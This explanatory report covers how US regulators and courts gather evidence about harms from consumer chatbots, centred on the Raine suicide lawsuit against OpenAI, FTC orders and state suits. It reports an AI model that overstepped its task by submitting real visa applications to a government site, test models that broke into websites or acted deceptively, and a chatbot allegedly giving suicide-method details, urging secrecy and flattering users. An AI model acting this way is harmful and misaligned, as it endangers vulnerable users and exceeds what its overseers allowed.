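# How governments test whether consumer AI products are harmful, and how AI companies answer

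## What regulators ask AI companies to show, and who must prove it

Consumer AI products are AI services that companies offer directly to the public: general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, companion apps that people use as a friend or partner, and image generators. To find out whether these products harm people, officials can, depending on the country, order a company to hand over documents, investigate it, set it a deadline, require an audit, suspend the service or require tests before release. In the United States and Europe, a company doesn't need a license to release a chatbot, so officials usually start looking for evidence after people have begun using it. If they find too little, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof.

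### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, details the allegations. The parents allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

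Their suit raises three separate questions: whether ChatGPT behaved badly, whether that behavior caused the death, and whether OpenAI knew of the risk or had tested for it.

Chat logs can show most of how the chatbot behaved. Adam's parents say ChatGPT gave him technical information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to write the first draft of a suicide note. OpenAI answered that the parents had quoted selectively, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Its lawyers counted more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot directed Adam to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts can be accurate. A chatbot that recommends help a hundred times and then offers to draft a suicide note has still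 failed badly, though a court might reasonably want to read the full transcripts.

Causation is harder to prove. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and pointed to Adam's messages about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. The parents rely partly on timing. Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, while the messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm rose from two or three a week to more than twenty. These figures are consistent with the chatbot deepening his crisis, but also with a crisis that was deepening anyway and led him to use the chatbot more. Nobody can observe what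 he would have done without ChatGPT. California courts instead ask whether the defendant's product or conduct was a substantial factor in the death, which is easier to answer, and under that test earlier risk factors do not automatically clear the defendant.

The company holds the best evidence of what it knew. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never stopped a conversation. The same software gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%. The parents also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in May 2024. Five days before the launch, the company replaced an instruction to refuse self-harm requests with one to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation".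 Whether a flat refusal protects a suicidal teenager better than a supportive reply is partly a clinical question. The parents cite a group of clinicians who recommended that the chatbot immediately state that it is not human and refer the user to a person.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post conceding that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The post is good evidence of what the company knew in August 2025, but it gives no date for when the company found out, and the parents' case on knowledge depends heavily on that date.

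The courts have moved slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve ChatGPT suits over the objection of Adam's father and paused them until a new judge took over. In August 2026 that judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

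### The kinds of harm at issue

Regulators and plaintiffs also raise harms other than self-harm, and the proof they need varies considerably. Claims about delusion raise the same problem of causation as the Raine case, and sometimes the victim never used the product. Fortune (2025) reported on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. When the claim is about dangerous advice, there can be fewer steps to prove between the chatbot's answer and the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

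Sexual content involving minors includes both sexual images of children and sexual conversations with child users. In many countries, a generated sexual image of a child is itself illegal, so an investigator who gets one from an image generator doesn't need to find someone who was injured. Privacy law often works similarly, because a company can break it by collecting a child's data without proper consent, whatever happens to the data afterwards. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action over children's data on behalf of a mother and her two children.

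Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it deceived consumers with unfounded claims of safety. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue under its consumer protection law. The suits also list a wide range of injuries, including encouragement of violence, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Damage to critical thinking is an effect on society as a whole, as are effects on elections and public debate. Chat logs are little use for proving such effects. Researchers would have to compare large groups of people with and without the product and rule out other differences between them.

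Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and objects to their "nebulous definitions" of harm and to talk of online addiction. Clear definitions matter in practice because a company cannot test for an undefined harm. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, still accepts that child suicides and other recent events establish a need for effective rules.

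### Who carries the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under most consumer law, that burden falls on the regulator. The company releases its product, and a regulator that wants to stop or punish something must later prove a violation. In a civil case, this usually means showing that a violation is more likely than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company wins and the product stays on sale.

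Private plaintiffs such as the Raines generally face the same rule. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), one of their theories is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents have to prove that. California courts also recognize a second theory, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about an industrial loader, that helps plaintiffs considerably. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

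Drug manufacturers, by contrast, must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In the United States, they must show this to the Food and Drug Administration, normally through controlled trials in which some patients receive the drug and others receive a placebo or an existing treatment. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even if there is no evidence that it has harmed anyone.

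Information orders, mandatory risk assessments and audits fall between these two systems. An information order legally requires a company to provide documents, data or written answers. A risk assessment is the company's own written analysis of the harms its product may cause and the steps it takes against them. In an audit, an outside body examines the company's claims or its compliance.

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
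|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection suit | The regulator, after release | The regulator loses and the product stays on sale |
| Information order | The company, on demand | Nothing follows automatically; the regulator may keep investigating |
| Mandatory risk assessment | The company, at times the law fixes | The regulator can challenge the assessment as inadequate |
| Audit | An outside body, with access to the company's records | The auditor can qualify or withhold a favorable opinion |
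| Approval before sale | The maker, before release | The product stays off the market |

All three intermediate tools make the company produce evidence or open its records to someone who will, but the regulator usually still has to prove that the product is harmful. Under these tools, a company can also break the law by ignoring an information order or filing an empty risk assessment, even if its chatbot has hurt nobody. Duties to test before release, of the kind associated with California's Adam's Law, are closer to the rules for medicines.

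The main argument for moving the burden of proof toward companies is that they have the evidence. OpenAI holds the chat logs, moderation scores and test results, while the Raines learned about their son's chats by searching his devices after he died. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general sent a letter asking thirteen AI companies for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter did not change who bears the legal burden of proof.

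Requiring full approval, as regulators do for medicines, would be difficult for chatbots. A chatbot has no fixed list of uses, and its maker may alter it within weeks of any trial, whereas a drug is a fixed compound approved for stated conditions. Delay would also keep the product from people it would have helped, which is similar to Ambrose's objection to blanket bans for minors.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

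Most American consumer cases against AI companies depend on whether a practice is "unfair" or "deceptive" under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits both. Each term has its own test. Many state statutes use similar language, with local differences.

A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test could apply to a company that knows its chatbot's self-harm safeguards weaken in long conversations but neither warns users nor interrupts them.

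Death and serious physical injury clearly count as substantial injury. Emotional distress alone ordinarily does not, under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1980, which is a problem for complaints about loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. The FTC would not have to wait for a death, because likely injury is enough, but it would still need evidence that the weakening safeguards create a real risk.

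On avoidability, the FTC would argue that users, especially children and people in crisis, cannot guard against a defect they have never heard of. The maker might reply, as OpenAI did about Adam, that the user broke the terms of use and disguised his purpose. That defense is stronger if getting past the safeguards took a lot of effort, and weak if an ordinary long conversation is enough to weaken the safeguards.

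The FTC would weigh the benefits of the specific practice, so it would not have to show that chatbots do more harm than good overall. The maker could argue that some users value long, uninterrupted conversations and that false alarms are a nuisance. Those arguments are much weaker if an inexpensive change, such as a pause and a referral to a crisis line, would preserve most of the benefit.

A statement, omission or other practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. For example, the eight states challenge the 12+ and 13+ age classifications that OpenAI claimed for its app. These are statements to the public, and a reasonable parent could take them to mean that the company had grounds for thinking the app suitable for a 13-year-old. They are almost certainly material, since parents use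 such ratings to choose apps. The main dispute would be over whether they misled anyone. The states could offer records of how the chatbot behaves with teenagers, or show that OpenAI lacked substantiation, the evidence a company must hold before it makes a factual claim. OpenAI could answer that an age classification describes a general category of content and is not a promise about each conversation.

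The states also object to the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". They may find it harder to win on this point, because courts often treat general praise as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

The FTC does not have to prove intent or actual injury to establish deception. A regulator can therefore win a deception case without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death, which may be why the eight states led with safety claims. Such a win would establish that the company misled people, but not how dangerous the product is.

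### Why failure to find harm does not show safety

Whether a model passes a safety test depends on what the testers try. The Raines' lawyers make this point about GPT-4o, citing a later OpenAI report. On their reading, OpenAI first tested the model with single prompts, and it scored 100% in the category covering instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns, which were closer to the way Adam used the product, the score fell to 73.5%.

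Sometimes the relevant test does not exist when a product is released. After releasing a version of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI built new evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance. On these tests, where higher is better, the August version scored 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, while the October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI therefore had no failing results on these tests to disclose in August, and a regulator who had seen only the launch results would have missed a large weakness. The company cautions that the error rates do not represent average use, so the low mental health score does not mean that the chatbot failed most distressed users. The size of the change in two months is a reason to doubt that findings about one version will hold for the next.

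Results from offline tests and live use can also differ. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments with a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, but said it would investigate differences between those experiments and its offline evaluations.

Deaths alone are a poor measure of harm. In a September 2025 interview that the Raines' lawyers quote, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. ChatGPT has so many users that some such deaths would occur even if it had no effect, so the estimate cannot show whether ChatGPT caused any of them.

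One bad transcript is enough to prove that a product can fail. Failures that are rare or unlike the test may not appear even in a thousand good transcripts, so it can remain uncertain whether the product is safe. When the regulator has the burden of proof, that uncertainty favors the company, even if it exists because nobody ran the right test.

### The main authorities

In the United States, the FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices and can order companies to provide information, while state attorneys general enforce their own states' laws. The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act and the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in 2023. Ofcom regulates online safety in Britain, and the eSafety Commissioner has powers over online services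 in Australia. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews many chatbots before the public can use them.

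## Federal information orders and investigations in the United States

Adam Raine's parents had to search his devices to learn what ChatGPT had told him, but the FTC can order OpenAI to hand over its files. It has two legal tools for this. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, collects information for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. A civil investigative demand is a civil subpoena for investigating a suspected violation. In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies that offer chatbots. In October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

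### How a 6(b) order works

FTC staff need the commissioners' approval to issue a 6(b) order. On September 10, 2025, the commissioners adopted a resolution authorizing a study of companion chatbots. The FTC announced that they had voted 3-0 to send the orders for the study.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* made the same 23 numbered demands of every company and gave each one 45 days from delivery to answer them, mostly for the period since January 1, 2022. Without an extension, the answers were due in late October 2025. Within the first 14 days, each company had to tell FTC staff which questions it could not answer in full because someone else held the information, and who held it. In its cover letter, the FTC (2025) also asked each company to arrange a call by September 25 to discuss timing and format. Staff can agree to narrow a demand, so a company's lawyers usually begin by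 negotiating.

A company official who prepared or supervised the answers must swear to them, and the company must explain any that are incomplete. It may withhold privileged material, such as advice from its lawyers, but it must log each item in enough detail for FTC staff to assess the claim of privilege.

The FTC may publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It must also give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential, with some statutory exceptions. These rules make it easier for a company to answer candidly. They also mean that parents could learn from a published study that some companies released a chatbot after rejecting a safeguard, but not which companies.

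The fine for ignoring a 6(b) order is small. Under the FTC Act, a company that still has not filed 30 days after a notice of default owes a daily penalty, which Congress set at $100 and inflation adjustments have raised to several hundred dollars. Alphabet or Meta could pay that indefinitely. Courts can exert more pressure by ordering the company to answer and holding it in contempt if it refuses. Lying carries a greater risk than not responding, because anyone who willfully makes a false statement in the report commits a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The company must also name the people who prepared its answers, which would help prosecutors identify whom to investigate.

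### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

The seven recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of the companion app Character.AI), Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders reached six corporate groups. The FTC probably sent Instagram a separate order as a precaution, because it told recipients not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries. Neither Anthropic nor Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, received an order.

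The study covers more than apps sold as companions. The FTC's definition takes in any generative AI service that can simulate human communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. That includes ChatGPT. The FTC listed eight subjects of inquiry, namely how the companies:

- make money from user engagement;
- process what users type and generate replies;
- develop and approve characters;
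- measure, test and monitor for negative impacts before and after release;
- reduce negative impacts, particularly on children;
- tell users and parents about features, intended audience, risks and data handling;
- enforce their own rules, such as age limits; and
- use or share personal information from conversations.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who had pressed for the study, pointed to signs that employees might have warned their companies about releasing chatbots without doing enough to protect young users. The FTC therefore demanded all documents about concerns employees, agents or contractors had raised over negative impacts.

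These records can help show what a company knew and when. For each version of a product, the company must describe its pre-release tests, the thresholds it applied, the safeguards it considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them. It must also give the job title of whoever approved the release. In the Raine case, the parents allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short, but they have had to argue this without full access to its internal records. A regulator with the company's full answers could compare the test dates with the launch date.

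The FTC defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect that relates even partly to a chatbot's replies, usage or design. A company therefore cannot omit an incident just because nobody has proved that the chatbot caused it. This broad definition also makes companies hard to compare. A company that looks carefully for harm and logs mild complaints will, even if its product is safer, report more negative impacts than one that barely looks.

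The demands about usage are more precise. For each month, the companies must report the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the minutes users spend on the product per day, by age group. Only the heaviest 5% of users exceed the 95th percentile. That figure is useful because an average can hide a small group of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours, as Adam Raine did by March 2025. The companies must also report monthly revenue by age group and describe their plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent. The usage and revenue figures could show that a company profits from minors' heavy use, but not that heavy use harms them.

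The best evidence of causation may be in the companies' own experiments. The FTC demanded research, from any period, on links between a product and negative impacts. Its definition of research includes A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Because the groups are chosen at random, if one later shows more signs of distress, the version is the likely cause. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a live chatbot. However, companies mostly use A/B tests to measure engagement, and many of these tests may not measure distress.

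The FTC also cannot obtain results from tests that nobody ran. It excluded anything that federal communications privacy law forbids a company to disclose, which may keep some private conversations out of the study. It did ask for complaints without the complainants' names and for representative samples of chatbot replies on certain subjects, but the companies choose the samples.

In January 2026, the FTC's page for the study, *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*, showed only the orders' title. By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the vote, the agency had published no findings. This is not unusually slow. The FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published a staff report in September 2024. Its study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year. The agency is not required to publish by a fixed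 date.

Delay matters more for chatbots than for most products. OpenAI's scores on its mental health tests changed a lot between August and October 2025, while companies were still preparing their answers to the orders. A report published in 2027 or 2028 could be good evidence of how companies made decisions in 2025, but not of how dangerous their products are by then.

### How a civil investigative demand works

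A civil investigative demand also starts with a resolution by the commissioners, but the resolution can cover a whole field. In November 2023 they approved a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI. With such a resolution in place, a demand needs only one commissioner's signature.

The demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law applies. It can require documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony under oath. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient has relevant information, but it does not need proof of a violation or even of an injury. It can therefore also send demands to people and organizations it does not suspect of anything.

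Each demand sets a deadline, which staff can extend. The recipient may ask the commissioners to cancel or narrow the demand. A recipient that fails to answer is not fined automatically. The FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the recipient risks contempt only if it disobeys the court. Knowingly false answers can bring criminal charges under the general federal laws on false statements, and false testimony under oath can be perjury.

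The public cannot obtain the material through a freedom of information request. The FTC can use it in its own case and share it with Congress, and with other federal and state law enforcers that agree to keep it confidential. The FTC will normally report what it learns from a study without linking confidential facts to a company, but in an enforcement case it has to show what a named company did.

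### From the 2023 demand to the 2026 investigation

The FTC's first known investigation of a chatbot maker became public in July 2023, when The Washington Post published a leaked 20-page demand for information sent to OpenAI. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy and data security or risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm. It asked for complaints about false or disparaging statements ChatGPT had made about real people, and for details of a March 2023 bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment information. The FTC has not publicly announced a complaint or settlement from the inquiry. Staff may have found no violation, or found one too hard to prove, and the agency does not have to say which.

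The 2026 investigation covers more companies and had a different trigger. During the year, AI developers disclosed that unreleased models had broken into websites or acted deceptively or aggressively in tests. The FTC launched its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and confirmed it on September 30, after the New York Post had reported it. A spokesperson declined to comment further, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. FTC investigations are normally nonpublic, so even this confirmation was unusual. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents, and notes that it came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord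 at the White House.

On October 14 the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of what is known about their contents comes from the news site Axios, where Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, relied on one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. On October 26, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed the next step. The main points have different sources:

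| Point | Source |
|---|---|
| The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | FTC spokesperson, September 30 |
| The investigation began in the summer of 2026 | Reporting by CBS News |
| OpenAI and Anthropic received subpoenas about possible consumer protection violations | FTC spokesperson, by October 15 |
| Each demand runs to more than 50 pages | Unnamed source, to Axios |
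| The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies | Unnamed source, to Axios |
| The FTC has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | FTC spokesperson, October 26 |
| Individuals at other AI companies have received demands to testify | FTC spokesperson, October 26, without names |

The unnamed source also told Axios on October 15 that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. Eleven days later, the agency confirmed that it had sent demands for executives' testimony, which makes the source's other details more credible. The source also said the FTC would then send demands to outside AI organizations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) had already named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as part of the investigation.

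The FTC has not said which practice it suspects. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither CBS News nor ABC News described any specific conduct under examination. This matters because the 2026 incidents have no obvious link to consumers. A model that breaks into a stranger's website during a test may harm the website's owner without harming anyone who uses the company's chatbot.

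The FTC could compare the marketing materials it requested with a company's incident records. If the company told customers that it tested its models in secure conditions and the records show otherwise, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive without proving that anyone was hurt. It could make a similar argument using the privacy policies if an incident exposed personal data. An unfairness case would be harder because the FTC would have to show actual or likely injury to consumers.

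OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, and Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the early reports (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On the day the FTC confirmed the demands for testimony, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Curi reported that the company warned investors in the filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of Anthropic's models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. By early December, the FTC had announced no complaint or settlement, and no further step in the investigation had become public.

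### What the FTC can win

An investigation can end without any action. If the FTC finds a violation, it usually negotiates a consent order, in which the company accepts binding terms, typically without admitting that it broke the law. The terms often last 20 years. They can prohibit particular claims, require a safety or privacy program and make the company report on its compliance.

The FTC can act against a company over an accuracy claim without identifying anyone the product harmed. In a 2025 case, it alleged that Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The consent order required Workado to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and the company paid nothing.

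The FTC has a harder time getting money from companies. It had long used one section of the FTC Act to win refunds in federal court, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section allows only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, which requires it to win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 this way.

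Bot Mutiny cites an ABC News report that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government. A company generally owes none the first time it commits an unfair or deceptive practice. Penalties apply mainly when a company breaks a specific FTC rule or an existing order, and they can exceed $50,000 per violation. For chatbot makers, the most important such rule is the one under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. When the FTC announced the 2025 study, it listed compliance with that rule as one of its interests. It may be easier to fine a company for how it collected a child's data than for what its chatbot said to the child.

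A company that accepts a consent order without paying anything can still face large penalties if it violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. If OpenAI or Anthropic accepted an order about safety claims, a later incident that contradicted those claims could bring penalties, though the first incident probably could not.

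A consent order is limited evidence of harm, however. The FTC publishes its allegations, but no judge or jury has tested them. Whether or not they are true, the company may settle to avoid years of litigation, and the agency may settle to avoid the risk of losing. The facts in the complaint are better evidence of whether a chatbot is dangerous than the company's acceptance of the terms.

### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

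Both FTC tools depend on officials asking for information. A duty to report incidents would give officials some of that information without a request, and the White House tried to create one in October 2026. President Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force at the start of that month, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The force's leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs it, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor, and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael.

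Its first case came from Anthropic, which had been testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the department on October 8.

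The next day, the force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

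The legal force of the instruction is doubtful. A White House task force has no general power to fine a private company, and an agency can penalize a company for not reporting only if a statute or rule requires the report. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the instruction as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, including government contracts and the FTC investigation. These reasons are strongest for the few large developers that deal regularly with the federal government, and much weaker for a small maker of companion apps.

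The force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays. The leaders put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. A day later, three federal agencies published practices, which Hoefer notes are voluntary, for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and related work.

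Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. That is reasonable, but the record will contain only what developers are asked to report. Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks are security problems, but a teenager can talk to a chatbot about suicide for months without any intrusion, and perhaps without a jailbreak. Unless the government defines incidents more broadly, developers could comply in full and report nothing about the harms alleged in the Raine case. A reporting system for consumer products would need categories such as self-harm, delusion and sexual contact with minors, and a rule for deciding when a conversation is serious enough to report.

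### Whether leniency produces more disclosure

The force changed its approach in November. At a White House meeting on the 12th, officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page. They argued that existing standards for taking regulatory action might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on information sharing.

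Accounts differ on whom the advice was meant to protect. Emergent describes it as relief for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a discussion about encouraging operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. The difference matters because a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while an AI developer that reports its own model's behavior may be admitting a failure.

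A White House memo issued on December 7 fits the narrower account better. According to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026), the memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and eases liability for companies. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026) describes the request as aimed particularly at sectors such as power, water, health and transportation. The memo may not protect an AI developer that reports harm caused by its own chatbot or test model.

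The case for leniency is that companies will report fewer incidents if they expect punishment, because each report gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence against them. Industry groups make the same argument about cyberattacks. A 2015 federal law protects companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats, and *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that 35 groups were pressing Congress to extend that protection before it expired in December. They may be right, but their members would benefit from the protection whether or not it led them to share more.

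That law lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The federal government was shut down for the same six weeks, so comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the lapse would not isolate the law's effect. Any fall in sharing could reflect either the lost protection or the absence of officials to receive the data.

Research on other industries supports leniency for companies that report their own violations, but leniency is worth more to a company that otherwise expects to be caught. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency program that reduced sanctions for such companies. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity for what they reported, or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. In AI, the October instruction carried no stated penalty for silence, so a company could often protect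 itself just as well by saying nothing.

Experience in aviation suggests that it also matters who receives the reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program that let pilots report safety problems without punishment, but many distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed identifying details before sharing them, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The Super Intelligence Force, which wants AI companies to report incidents, has no such separation. Ferguson helps lead it and also chairs the agency that is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents.

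Events in October could easily discourage other companies from reporting incidents. Anthropic reported the visa applications on October 8, received a demand for documents on October 14 and faced demands for its executives' testimony by October 26. The report did not cause the FTC's investigation, which had opened months earlier, but another developer's lawyers might still advise saying less. But Anthropic did come forward before anyone had offered it leniency. Officials might have discovered the applications themselves, since the incident involved a government website, so an incident that only the company could know about would be a better test of leniency.

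Officials could best judge the policy by taking incidents that came to light through victims, journalists or auditors and checking what share the companies had already reported. The total number of reports will not be enough, because it could rise either because companies are more candid or because their models misbehave more often. If the share already reported rose after agencies offered protection, and the companies' reports contained enough detail to act on, the argument for leniency would be much stronger.

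Federal agencies can also promise leniency only on their own behalf. Without an act of Congress, their promise would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day the FTC sent its demands.

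## State attorneys general: demand letters, deadlines and lawsuits

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general, most of them from states, wrote to thirteen AI companies, asking them to make sixteen changes to their chatbots and reply by January 16, 2026. The companies did not have to reply. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and OpenAI had to respond to that suit because a defendant that ignores a lawsuit normally loses by default.

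### From public letter to settlement

An attorney general can send a public letter without a judge's approval and without proving anything in it. Attorneys general usually use these letters to ask for a meeting, where the state's lawyers can learn what the company is prepared to change and tell its lawyers what might prevent a lawsuit. The company is free to ignore the letter and decline the meeting.

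The first binding step is usually a civil investigative demand. Most attorneys general can issue one under their state's consumer protection law before suing, and it works much like the FTC's. In Texas, a company can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand, but hiding or destroying documents to evade it is a crime. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sent demands to Meta and Character Technologies in August 2025 to find out whether they had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In May 2026 he opened an investigation into Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

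A state can also sue without sending a demand first. The company must then preserve evidence, answer the allegations and hand over relevant documents. It can keep offering the product unchanged unless a judge orders otherwise.

Many cases end in a settlement, which binds the company even if it admits nothing. If a court enters the terms as a judgment, a company that breaks them risks contempt. Sometimes the company instead signs an "assurance of voluntary compliance". In Texas, the state can use a breach of one as initial proof that the company violated consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, signed such an assurance in 2024 after advertising a very low error rate for its software, which summarizes hospital records. It paid no penalty but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

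### The December 2025 letter

Forty-four attorneys general signed a letter about AI in August 2025. By December, attorneys general were making much more specific demands, and their main complaint was about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025).

The attorneys general defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging impulsive actions. They attributed it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's replies and the developer trains the model to produce replies that score well. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the model can learn to agree with them when they are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The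 company later traced the problem partly to its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

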